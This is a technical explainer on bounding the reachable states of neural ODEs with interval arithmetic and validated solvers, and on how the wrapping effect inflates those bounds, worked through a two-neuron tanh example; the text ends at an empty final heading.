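# Bounding the states a neural ODE can reach, and how the wrapping effect inflates the bounds

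## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and what a bound must guarantee

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a model whose state changes continuously in time at a rate given by a neural network. A numerical solver follows the state from the input to the output, whereas an ordinary network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Engineers use neural ODEs to classify images, fit measurements taken at irregular times and control machines.

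Some of those uses are safety-critical, and for these a developer needs to know what the model can do from every starting state that may occur, including untested ones. Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the model can reach. Such a region can be correct but too large to be useful, so much of the research aims to keep it small as time goes on.

### From layers to time steps

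Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, started from the residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to the state instead of replacing it:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k))

This is Euler's method, perhaps the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, with a time step of length 1: take the current rate of change f, follow it in a straight line for one step, then compute the rate again. Now use N layers and let each advance time by only 1/N, so that the correction becomes f(h(k))/N. As N grows, the jumps shrink towards a smooth path, the solution of

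x′(t) = f(x(t)), x(0) = u

where u is the input and f is the neural network. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) derives estimates for the gap between the N-layer path and the smooth one. The continuous version gives up little accuracy. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues measured a test error of 0.42% for a neural ODE with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million.

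The flow Φ(t, u) maps a starting state u to the state at time t. It is well defined only if each starting state has exactly one trajectory. A standard condition for this is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference between f(x) and f(y) never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between x and y. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption, and networks built from smooth activations such as tanh satisfy it. Under this condition, two different trajectories never meet.

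### A two-neuron example with a known answer

For most neural ODEs nobody can write the flow down, so nobody can say exactly how much a computed region overshoots. A very small network avoids the problem:

x₁′ = −tanh(x₂)
x₂′ = tanh(x₁)

The weights here are hand-picked, not trained, but the form is standard. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, uses a two-dimensional benchmark that also passes the state through a layer of tanh neurons and then a linear layer, but with ten neurons instead of two. Close to the origin, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and the state circles the origin anticlockwise about once every 6.3 time units. The starting states are all points with both coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1. This square is called a box of half-width 0.1.

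Consider the quantity V = ln cosh(x₁) + ln cosh(x₂). The derivative of ln cosh(x) is tanh(x), so along any trajectory

V′ = tanh(x₁)·x₁′ + tanh(x₂)·x₂′ = −tanh(x₁)tanh(x₂) + tanh(x₂)tanh(x₁) = 0

V therefore never changes. Within the starting box it is largest at the corners, where it equals 2 ln cosh(0.1), or about 0.00998. A coordinate is largest in size when the other is zero, and solving ln cosh(m) = 0.00998 gives m ≈ 0.1415, so neither coordinate ever exceeds about 0.142 in size. No smaller bound would hold, because a trajectory from a corner follows a closed curve that crosses both axes at distance m from the origin.

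The flow also preserves area. Chen and colleagues proved that the logarithm of a probability density, followed along a trajectory, changes at a rate equal to minus the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the derivative matrix of f. In the example, x₁′ does not depend on x₁ and x₂′ does not depend on x₂, so both diagonal entries are zero. Densities therefore stay constant along trajectories, and the flow carries the box of area 0.04 to a set of area 0.04 at every later time.

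None of this depends on how long the model runs. If a method bounds the coordinates by 0.3 after ten time units, the excess over 0.142 is error introduced by the method.

The example also shows why a guarantee for the neural ODE does not automatically cover a residual network with the same f. Starting from the corner (0.1, 0.1), the neural ODE ends about 0.1415 from the origin after one time unit. The residual network ends at about 0.200 with one layer, 0.149 with ten and 0.142 with a hundred. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the gap for the one-layer case and enlarge the region for one model by that amount, so that a safety proof carries over to the other. Their error formula, half the derivative of f times f somewhere along the trajectory, gives at most 0.071 per coordinate here. Adding that to 0.1415 gives about 0.212, which covers the one-layer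 network.

### The verification task

Let X₀ be a set of starting states and T the time horizon, the last moment for which the guarantee must hold. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states Φ(t, u) with u in X₀. Given a set of unsafe states, the task is to show that no trajectory from X₀ enters that set at any time up to T.

Simulation is the obvious way to check safety, but it can't prove that a system is safe, because there are infinitely many starting states and each run covers only one. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 0.14, and T is 7, enough for a full turn. The system is unsafe, since trajectories from the corners reach x₁ = 0.1415. But only about one starting state in 4,000 is close enough to a corner to reach an unsafe state, so a thousand simulations from randomly chosen starting states would all miss the problem almost four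 times out of five. More simulations would improve the odds of finding it. A smaller problem is that solvers follow each trajectory only to within a tolerance.

A simulation that reaches the unsafe set is still useful, because it is a counterexample to safety. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for a counterexample, from verification, the proof that none exists. TNODEV begins with falsification, simulating from the corners, the centre and some random points of the starting box. In the two-neuron example, the corners would expose the fault at once, but in general the worst starting states need not be at corners.

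Verification uses an enclosure, a computed set that contains the whole reachable set. If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, no reachable state is unsafe. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use the same one-way inference in *Neural Abstractions*, where they replace a nonlinear model with a neural ODE that has a bounded disturbance and covers all of the original's behaviour. If the replacement is safe, so is the original.

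A method is sound if its enclosure contains every reachable state. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast this with completeness, which also requires every point in the computed set to be the end of a real trajectory. Their own method is sound but incomplete, as most are, because exact reachable sets usually can't be computed. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *End Cover for Initial Value Problem*, aim for something in between, a finite collection of boxes that contains every end state and overshoots the true set by at most a chosen ε in each coordinate.

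A useful enclosure must be tight as well as sound. The whole plane is a sound enclosure for the two-neuron example, but it is useless. Suppose the unsafe states are now those with x₁ ≥ 0.15. The system is safe, with a margin of 0.0085. An enclosure of half-width 0.145 proves this, but one of half-width 0.16 overlaps the unsafe set and so cannot prove it. The user cannot tell this false alarm from a real one, because a failed check can mean either an unsafe trajectory or a loose enclosure. TNODEV therefore has three verdicts: SAFE when the proof succeeds, FALSIFIED when a simulation has found a violation, and UNKNOWN when it runs out of time or attempts without a proof or a violation.

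The reachtube is the sequence of enclosures from the start to the horizon, but definitions differ on whether it covers every moment in between. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a list of sets at separate moments. That paper's own enclosures hold with a chosen statistical confidence, not with certainty. The TNODEV paper (Sayed and colleagues) takes the union over every moment from start to horizon. The task as stated requires the second definition. In the two-neuron example, no coordinate exceeds 0.101 at time 0 or at time 1.58, a quarter turn later, but halfway between the two the corners reach 0.1415. Sets at those two times alone would miss an excursion into x₁ ≥ 0.14.

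### Classifiers and controllers

For an image classifier, only the state at the final time matters, and the developer fixes that time before training. The starting set consists of one image and all its small perturbations. In the MNIST tests that Sayed and colleagues ran with TNODEV, each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.5/255, half a grey level, so the starting set is a box in 784 dimensions. The unsafe set contains every output in which some wrong digit scores at least as high as the right one. If the enclosure of the outputs does not overlap the unsafe set, no perturbation in the starting set can change the label.

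On the smaller of two networks, TNODEV, which carried boxes through the differential equation, certified 29 of 50 images as robust. NNV 2.0, which uses a more flexible set shape, certified 49 of the same 50. If both tools are sound, at least 20 of the images that TNODEV failed to certify were robust, so those failures were false alarms. The loss arose in the differential equation. The true set of states there has flat faces that need not line up with the coordinate axes, and even the tightest box around such a set includes states that the model cannot reach. In its quicker mode, though, TNODEV took only about a fifth of NNV 2.0's time per image.

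When the system includes a controller, the bounds must cover every moment up to T. One standard benchmark is a car with adaptive cruise control. The car ahead brakes at 2 m/s², and for five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. The unsafe set contains all combinations of positions and speeds that break this rule. A neural ODE describes the motion of the cars, and a separate network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so a proof has to propagate the set of possible states through the two networks alternately, fifty times. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues treat the unrolled loop as one long network that alternates ordinary layers with differential equations, so a single definition covers both classifiers and controllers. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval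 Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use interval analysis for the controller case.

### Calculating with intervals and sets

Interval arithmetic replaces each number by an interval and defines every operation so that the result contains all values the ordinary operation could produce:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
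- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

Thus [1, 2] − [0.5, 3] = [−2, 1.5], and [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8], since the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8. For an increasing function such as tanh, it is enough to evaluate the two endpoints, so tanh([−0.1, 0.1]) = [−0.0997, 0.0997]. The upper end is 0.09967 to five places, and the computer has to round it outwards, to 0.0997. Rounding to 0.0996 would exclude some true values, and the bound would no longer be sound. In the two-neuron example, this means that neither coordinate changes faster than 0.0997 per time unit as long as the state stays inside the starting box.

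In several dimensions, one interval per coordinate makes a box. With centre c and half-widths r₁, …, rₙ it contains the points x that satisfy

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every i

A ball of radius δ contains the points with ‖x − c‖ ≤ δ, where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. An ellipsoid is a ball under a different measure of distance. Choose a symmetric matrix M, the metric, for which xᵀMx is positive whenever x is not zero, and take the points with

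√((x − c)ᵀ M (x − c)) ≤ δ

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ball again. If M has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and δ = 0.1, the condition around the origin becomes x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 0.01, an ellipse that extends 0.1 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. Nonzero entries off the diagonal tilt the ellipse, but changing the half-widths of a box cannot tilt the box.

The shape that fits best changes over time. At the start of the two-neuron example, the box matches the set exactly, with area 0.04, while the smallest ball around it has area 0.063. After an eighth of a turn, the smallest ball is almost unchanged, but the smallest box has half-width 0.1415 and area 0.080, twice that of the set inside it. A method that draws a new box around the rotated set at every step and carries the whole box forward keeps adding excess area of this kind. This accumulation is called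 the wrapping effect.

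## Computing one guaranteed time step with interval arithmetic

An ordinary solver moves one state forward by a short time h and accepts a small error, whereas a validated solver moves a whole set of states forward and must bound the error. That error depends on where the trajectories go during the step, which the solver has not yet computed. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes Ramon Moore's two-stage solution from the 1960s. The first stage finds a rough box that contains every trajectory for the whole step. The second uses this box to bound the error, which gives a tighter box for the end of the step. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025), all validated algorithms appear to alternate these two stages.

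### The rough box

Let X₀ be the box at the start of the step and B a candidate for the rough box. Write f(B) for the box of rates of change that interval arithmetic gives when the state ranges over B. The test is

X₀ + [0, h]·f(B) ⊆ B

The left side contains every point reachable from X₀ within time h at rates in f(B). If it fits inside B, every trajectory that starts in X₀ stays in B for the whole step.

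In the two-neuron example, take h = 0.1 and let B have half-width 0.12. Since tanh(0.12) = 0.11943, neither coordinate can move by more than 0.01195 during the step. The left side has half-width 0.1120 after rounding up, which is less than 0.12, so the test passes. If B has half-width 0.11, the left side has half-width 0.11096 and the test fails, even though no trajectory gets beyond 0.1095 during this step. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a trajectory leaves B, and the solver has to try another box or a shorter step.

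The proof that a passed test is enough uses the Picard operator P. Take a starting state u in X₀ and any continuous path y that stays in B, whether or not it solves the equation, and define a new path by

(Py)(t) = u + ∫₀ᵗ f(y(s)) ds

The new path Py starts at u, and its velocity at each time is the value of f at that point on the old path y. A path y solves the differential equation from u exactly when Py = y. If y stays in B, its rates all lie in the box f(B), and so does their average. The integral up to time t is then t times some point of f(B), so Py stays in X₀ + [0, h]·f(B). The test has shown that this set lies in B, so P maps every path in B to a path in B.

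*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) completes the argument with Schauder's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies because the paths Py have bounded speed, and it gives at least one path y in B with Py = y. That path is a solution, and it is the only one from u because f is Lipschitz.

*Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016) and other accounts use Banach's fixed-point theorem. It gives both existence and uniqueness, but it also requires P to be a contraction, meaning that P brings any two paths closer by a fixed factor. For a ball of radius r around the starting state, Zhang and Yap require h < r/M for P to map paths in the ball to paths in the ball, where M is the greatest speed there, and h < 1/L for P to be a contraction, where L is the Lipschitz constant. In the two-neuron example L is 1, so a step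 of 0.1 satisfies the second condition. Schauder's theorem still works when the second condition fails.

Some equations have solutions that do not exist for all time. Qian and Platzer illustrate their method on x′ = x² with starting values between 1 and 1.25. The solution from 1.25 goes to infinity at time 0.8, and for these starting values no box passes the plain test once h exceeds 0.2. A tanh network is Lipschitz everywhere, so its solutions exist for all time, and the first stage only has to bound them.

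The solver still needs an initial guess for B. DynIbex, a tool built by Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, simulates the step without guarantees, encloses the start and end states in a box, and enlarges that box by 10%. In the two-neuron example, this gives a half-width of about 0.12. If the test fails, DynIbex tries again with the left side as the new candidate, and after a set number of failures it halves the step. If the test passes, the left side is also a valid rough box, so the solver can repeat the calculation with it. In the example, this reduces the half-width from 0.12 to 0.1120, then to 0.1112, and it settles near 0.1111.

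*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to learned models. In each step, it approximates the flow by a polynomial, then adjusts an interval around the polynomial until the Picard operator maps the enclosure into itself.

### Bounding a network and its Jacobian

To compute f(B) for a network, the solver works through the layers in order. An affine layer computes Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b. If the inputs form a box with centre c and half-widths r, the rules for adding and multiplying intervals give an output box with

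centre Wc + b, half-widths |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The solver then applies tanh to the two ends of each interval, and the resulting box is the input to the following layer.

The two-neuron network has the form f(x) = tanh(Wx), where W has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Each neuron depends on only one coordinate, so interval arithmetic gives the tightest possible box for f. Interval bounds are usually looser. For example, suppose two hidden neurons compute a = tanh(x₁ + x₂) and b = tanh(x₁ − x₂), and the output is a + b. Over the starting box of half-width 0.1, each neuron's value lies in [−0.1974, 0.1974], so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.3948 on the output. The true maximum is 2·tanh(0.1), or about 0.1993. The interval bound is too large because it adds the two neurons' maxima, even though a reaches its maximum only at x₂ = 0.1 and b only at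 x₂ = −0.1.

The second stage also needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂·tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the chain rule gives

J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁

Here D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1 − tanh²(zᵢ) for each hidden neuron, where zᵢ is that neuron's input. The entry is largest when zᵢ is closest to zero. The solver already has an interval for each zᵢ, so it can compute an interval for each entry and multiply the matrices with interval arithmetic. Each additional layer adds one diagonal matrix and one weight matrix to the product. In the two-neuron example, the non-zero entries of J over B have absolute values in [0.9857, 1].

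This works for smooth activations such as tanh. The common ReLU activation, max(0, x), has a derivative that jumps at zero, so the error formulas below do not apply to it directly.

### The tighter box at the end of the step

Taylor's theorem gives the exact error of an Euler step. For each coordinate i there is some moment ξ during the step with

xᵢ(h) = xᵢ(0) + h·xᵢ′(0) + (h²/2)·xᵢ″(ξ)

Nobody knows ξ, but the first stage has proved that the state at that moment lies in B. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the state is J(x)f(x). The solver can therefore bound the error by evaluating this product over the whole of B:

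X₁ = X₀ + h·f(X₀) + (h²/2)·J(B)f(B)

The last term is the truncation remainder. In the two-neuron example, X₀ contributes a half-width of 0.1 and the Euler term adds 0.1 × tanh(0.1), or 0.00997. The entries of J(B) have size at most 1 and those of f(B) at most 0.1195, so the remainder adds 0.005 × 0.1195, or about 0.0006, for a total half-width of 0.1106.

The tightest box around the true set has half-width 0.1095. The trajectory that goes furthest along the first axis starts at the corner (0.1, −0.1) and bends back during the step, so its second-order term is about −0.0005. The remainder interval extends to +0.0006. The difference between these two values accounts for almost all of the 0.0011 excess.

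The rough box from stage one can be loose, as long as it is correct, because it affects only the remainder, where it is multiplied by the small factor h²/2. Replacing its half-width of 0.12 with the refined 0.1120 lowers the final result by 0.00004.

More accurate formulas follow the same pattern. A Taylor method of order p keeps the terms up to hᵖ, evaluates them on X₀, and bounds the term in hᵖ⁺¹ over B. The solver computes the coefficients recursively, starting with the state itself as coefficient 0. Coefficient i is the Jacobian of coefficient i − 1 multiplied by f and divided by i.

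A Runge–Kutta method reaches a similar accuracy by evaluating f at several points within the step, without computing higher derivatives. But a guaranteed bound on its error still requires those derivatives. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot write the error as a sum over rooted trees, each representing one way of combining derivatives of f. The sum covers the nine trees with five nodes for a method of order 4, and 1,842 trees for a method of order 10.

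The larger problem is dimension, because evaluating a fourth derivative with n coordinates takes five nested loops, or n⁵ operations. That is 100,000 operations for n = 10, but about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a state with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The two authors conclude that their method is efficient only for problems of small dimension.

### Rounding outwards

The computer has to round outwards at every operation, starting when it reads the input. For example, the standard 64-bit number nearest to 0.3 is slightly smaller than 0.3, so a starting box that extends up to 0.3 loses a thin layer of starting states if the computer rounds to the nearest number.

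For functions such as tanh, a standard mathematical library may return a value that is wrong in the last digit, so the interval version has to add a margin. At 16 digits, rounding widens the interval very little in a single step, but the effect is visible with the four decimals used here, where 0.11194 was rounded up to 0.1120. Qian and Platzer avoid rounding errors in their proofs by requiring all coefficients and interval ends to be fractions, which a computer can add and multiply exactly.

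### The dependency problem

Let x lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The expression x − x is zero, but the subtraction rule gives [−0.2, 0.2], because it allows the first x to be 0.1 while the second is −0.1. This overestimation, called the dependency problem, can occur when a variable appears more than once in a formula. Neher and colleagues give an example in which rewriting the formula removes it. For x in [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives [1/3, 1] for x/(1 + x). The equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once and gives the exact range, [1/2, 2/3].

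The problem also arises in neural ODEs with a leak term. Many continuous-time recurrent networks have the form x′ = −x + tanh(wx), where the leak term −x makes the state decay when nothing drives it. This expression can't be rewritten so that x appears only once. With w = 2 and x in [−0.1, 0.1], the true rate of change never exceeds 0.0974 in size, but the interval bound is 0.1 + 0.1974 = 0.2974, about three times too large. With w = 1, the two terms nearly cancel, and the bound is about 600 times too large.

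The derivative helps. Pick a centre c in the interval X. By the mean value theorem,

g(x) ∈ g(c) + g′(X)·(X − c)

For the leak term with w = 2 and c = 0, g(c) is zero and the derivative −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)) lies in [0.922, 1]. The bound is therefore 0.1, close to the true value of 0.0974. The cancellation now happens between the numbers −1 and 2, before any interval becomes wide.

Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot use affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols. If x ranges over [0, 1], they write x = 0.5 + 0.5ε with ε in [−1, 1]. An Euler step of length 0.5 for x′ = −x is then x − 0.5x = 0.25 + 0.25ε, which gives the exact range [0, 0.5], while plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1].

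The dependency problem also limits how much a better time-stepping formula can tighten the bounds. In the two-neuron example, the second-order Taylor formula has a remainder of 0.00002, compared with 0.0006 for Euler. But if the solver evaluates the formula term by term, the half-width only falls from 0.1106 to 0.1105, because the second-order term also contains x₁ and interval arithmetic does not cancel it against the x₁ in the first term. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, apply the mean value theorem to the whole Taylor formula. In the example, this reduces the half-width to 0.1096, and the smallest possible value is 0.1095.

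### How long a step, and of what order

The rough box often limits the step size. For x′ = −λx with λ > 0, started from an interval of half-width r > 0 around zero, a candidate box of half-width b passes the test if r + hλb ≤ b, which requires h < 1/λ. The true solutions only shrink, but the test does not use this. If one part of a network decays at rate 1000 and the rest at rate 1, the solver must take steps shorter than 1/1000 for the whole system, even long after the fast part has died away. Such systems are called stiff. Neher and colleagues point out that the restriction is essentially the same as for Euler's method and applies whatever the order of the second stage.

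The restriction doesn't apply to the two-neuron network, because tanh never exceeds 1, so a large enough box always passes. But that box may be too large to be useful. For h = 1, its half-width must be at least 0.71, although no trajectory goes beyond 0.142.

Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce (2001), in *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness*, described choosing a large enough step as a major difficulty of this stage and proposed a test with more Taylor terms. For the plain leak, four terms raise the step limit from 1/λ to about 2.2/λ, but the limit still shrinks as λ grows. Neumaier (1993), in *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*, replaced the test with an existence theorem based on the rate at which neighbouring trajectories approach or separate, which is negative for a leak. He expected the theorem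 to need no step restriction on stiff systems, but the paper contains only the theory and leaves numerical results for a sequel.

The second stage also limits the step size. An ordinary Euler solver is stable on the plain leak for steps up to 2/λ, but Nedialkov and Jackson showed that a validated solver must also account for the remainder, which lowers the limit for Euler to about 1.24/λ. With larger steps, the computed intervals grow without bound even though the true solutions decay. Nedialkov and Jackson recommend a formula that uses Taylor terms from both ends of the step. With two terms at each end, its remainder is one sixth that of a Taylor method of the same order.

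Within these limits, a solver can take longer steps if it uses a higher-order method. The remainder of a method of order p is proportional to hᵖ⁺¹. Halving the step divides each remainder by 2ᵖ⁺¹ but doubles the number of steps, so the sum of the remainders falls by a factor of 2ᵖ, which is 2 for Euler and 16 for order 4. DynIbex adjusts the step automatically by comparing the remainder with a tolerance that the user sets. If the remainder is too large, it halves the step. Otherwise, it uses the comparison to choose the next step, which is at most 1.8 times as long.

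Automatic step-size control does not guarantee that the solver ever finishes, since it could keep shortening its steps. Zhang and Yap knew of no proof that the existing validated solvers halt. They prove that their own algorithm does, assuming the solutions exist, and the user need not choose a step size or an order.

A higher-order method does not always justify the extra computation. LRT-NG, a tool that follows one trajectory and surrounds it with a region of guaranteed size, offers only Runge–Kutta methods of orders 1, 2 and 4. *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka et al., 2020) explains that higher orders are slower and suffer considerably from the wrapping effect, so they bring little further improvement.

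Their measurements partly support this. On the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, the average volume of the enclosures was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at order 1 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ at orders 2 and 4. On a pole-balancing cart with a neural ODE as controller, orders 1 and 2 gave the same volume. The largest gain was on a quadcopter model, where order 2 cut the volume by a factor of 34. But this model has 17 dimensions, so the cut is equivalent to narrowing the enclosure by about a fifth in each.

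The comparison has two weaknesses. It includes no results above order 4, and it keeps the step fixed for each model, at 0.01 for the Brusselator and 0.00001 for the cart. With steps this short, the truncation error is already small, and a high-order method cannot use its main advantage, taking longer steps. The finding also may not carry over to other tools. In Flow*, a solver that encloses the states with polynomials, going from order 2 to order 4 shrank the volume by a factor of about 50 on the same Brusselator.

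Shorter steps also have diminishing returns. In the two-neuron example, two Euler steps of 0.05 give a half-width of 0.1105 at time 0.1, compared with 0.1106 for one step of 0.1. Even with a thousand steps, the half-width would stay above 0.1104, because each step starts again from a full box.

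## Why the bounds grow with the time horizon: the wrapping effect

In the two-neuron example, one Euler step of length 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.1106, about 1% more than the true value of 0.1095. A full turn takes 63 such steps, after which the box is more than thirty times as wide as the true set ever becomes. Neither a better formula nor a shorter step helps much.

### Separating the causes

Some of the growth is real, because trajectories can move apart. Neumaier shows that the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(μt), where μ, the logarithmic norm, is the highest relative rate at which the Jacobian J can lengthen a distance. For ordinary distance, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. In the two-neuron example, this matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and each off-diagonal entry is half the difference between two slopes of tanh. Both slopes lie between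 0.980 and 1 at the states the network visits, so μ is at most 0.0099. The distance between two trajectories therefore grows by at most 6.4% in a full turn.

Truncation error widens the bounds at every step, but its total falls as the steps get shorter. Neumaier writes the error of one step of length h as ρ + hσ, where ρ comes from rounding and hσ from truncation. A horizon T takes T/h steps, so the errors add up to Tρ/h + Tσ. The rounding part, Tρ/h, grows when the steps are very short, but with ρ near 10⁻¹⁶ and a thousand steps it is still only about 10⁻¹³. The dependency problem comes from repeated variables in a formula, so it depends on how the solver writes the formula.

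Suppose a solver uses the exact flow, calculates without rounding and finds the tightest box around any set. It still has to store a box at the end of each step and start the next step from that box. The growth in the bounds that this causes is called the wrapping effect.

Wrapping requires repeated steps, because each new box must also enclose the excess of the previous one. A poor fit at a single moment is a separate problem. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) illustrates it with the system x′ = 0, y′ = x², starting from the segment −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = 0. After one time unit, the states form an arc of the parabola y = x². Any convex set that contains both ends of the arc also contains their midpoint, (0, 1). The nearest reachable state is 0.618 away from that point, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. This excess arises even if the solver covers the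 whole time unit in one exact step.

### A rotating square

Close to the origin, the two-neuron network turns the plane almost rigidly. Take a square of half-width r and turn it by an angle h, between 0 and a quarter turn. The corner (r, −r) moves to a point whose first coordinate is

r·cos h + r·sin h

No other point of the square gets further along that axis, so this is the half-width of the tightest new box. Each step multiplies the half-width by cos h + sin h, even though rotating the square does not change its size.

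An eighth of a turn widens the box by a factor of √2. In what they call Moore's classical example, Zhang and Yap follow a square of width 0.1 through eight such steps. The square returns to its starting position, still 0.1 wide, but the computed box around it is sixteen times as wide, at 1.6. Neumaier also credits Moore with observing that wrapping can make simple interval methods overestimate severely even on easy problems, and Nedialkov and Jackson cite his 1966 book *Interval Analysis* for the effect.

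A natural response is to take shorter steps, but this makes the result worse:

| Steps per full turn | Growth of the half-width |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 72 |
| 32 | 178 |
| 100 | 366 |
| 1,000 | 515 |
| limit | 535 |

The limit follows from the identity (cos h + sin h)² = 1 + sin 2h. With N steps per turn, h is 2π/N, and the total growth is

(1 + sin(4π/N))^(N/2)

For large N the sine is close to 4π/N, and the expression tends to e^(2π), or about 535. The relative excess from re-boxing is about h per step, so halving the step halves the excess but doubles the number of steps. A truncation remainder, by contrast, shrinks at least as fast as h². Shorter steps also leave fewer chances for the square to line up with the axes again.

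With four steps per turn the bounds don't grow, because a square turned by 90° is again a box. A solver can't easily use this, because it would need a step of length 1.57. The rough box of the first stage must then have a half-width of about 1.53, so the remainder would be large. A general network also has no single angle at which its reachable set becomes a box again.

Wrapping also magnifies errors from every other source. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, repeatedly multiplies 1 by (1 + i)/√2, which turns it by 45° each time. The starting value is exact, but the computer can't store 1/√2 exactly, so the first product is already a very small box. A hundred further turns widen it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (Rump gives more than 10¹⁶, which is slightly too high). An initial rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes an uncertainty of about 0.1.

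A tool can keep its output tight by dividing the starting set into small boxes, but wrapping then increases the computing time. Zhang and Yap kept the overshoot below 0.02 on the rotating square with a solver that re-boxed at every step, and the number of output boxes rose over time. When the solver instead tracked the square's orientation internally, 85 boxes were enough at each of the nine times they checked, from the start to a full turn. In *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, Rump and Kashiwagi likewise attribute the growth to boxes having no orientation, and they call wrapping one of the major obstacles to solving differential equations over longer times.

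### Linear systems and the absolute-value matrix

The same calculation works for any linear system x′ = Ax. Over a short step h the flow multiplies the state by a matrix close to I + hA, where I is the identity. A matrix T turns a box with half-widths r into a set whose tightest box has half-widths |T|r, by the rule for affine layers. The diagonal entries of I + hA are close to 1, so taking absolute values leaves them unchanged. The off-diagonal entries haᵢⱼ become h|aᵢⱼ|. As h shrinks, the half-widths therefore follow

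r′ = Âr

where Â is A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values.

The tightest box around the true set at time t has half-widths |e^(At)|r(0), which come from multiplying the matrices for all the steps together and then taking absolute values once. The step-by-step method takes absolute values at every step before multiplying, so contributions of opposite sign can no longer cancel.

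This can turn decay into growth. Take

A = [[−1, −2], [2, −1]], Â = [[−1, 2], [2, −1]]

The eigenvalues of A are −1 ± 2i, so the true set rotates while it shrinks like e^(−t). The eigenvalues of Â are 1 and −3, so a square box grows like e^t. If both start with a half-width of 0.1, then at time 5 the true set has a half-width of 0.0009 and the box has a half-width of 14.8.

The logarithmic norm μ depends in the same way on how one measures distance. For this A, Neumaier's formulas give μ = −1 for ordinary distance and μ = +1 if distance is the largest coordinate difference, so that a ball is a square box.

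The half-width of 14.8 is the limit for very short steps. With an exact flow and steps of length h, each step multiplies the box's width by e^(−h)(cos 2h + sin 2h), as long as 2h is at most a quarter turn. This factor exceeds 1 only when h is below about 0.34. Ten steps of 0.5 give a half-width of 0.017 at time 5, but fifty steps of 0.1 give 2.5. Shortening the step to reduce truncation error can therefore make the enclosure grow instead of shrink.

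*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) states the corresponding result for iterations that apply the same matrix repeatedly. The true values converge if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The intervals depend instead on the spectral radius of the matrix of its entries' absolute values, and they diverge if it is above 1. For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by 45° and scales it by 0.8 has a spectral radius of 0.8. Its matrix of absolute values has a spectral radius of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, so fifty iterations widen the box by a factor of about 480.

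Some systems have no wrapping. Anguelov (1998), in *Aspects of interval analysis applied to initial-value problems for ordinary differential equations*, gives a condition for this that is exact for linear systems. A change of coordinates that maps boxes to boxes must make the right-hand side quasi-isotone, meaning that raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another. For a linear system, the off-diagonal entries of the matrix in the new coordinates must be zero or positive.

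If two neurons inhibit each other, as in [[−1, −2], [−2, −1]], replacing x₂ by −x₂ makes both off-diagonal entries positive, and boxes stay exact. The absolute-value matrix is the same as before, so the box again grows like e^t, but the true set grows just as fast. If one neuron excites the other and is inhibited by it, the same replacement only swaps the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so one of them is always negative. This is the case in the two-neuron example and in any circuit that oscillates because two neurons affect each other with opposite signs.

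### The two-neuron network over a full turn

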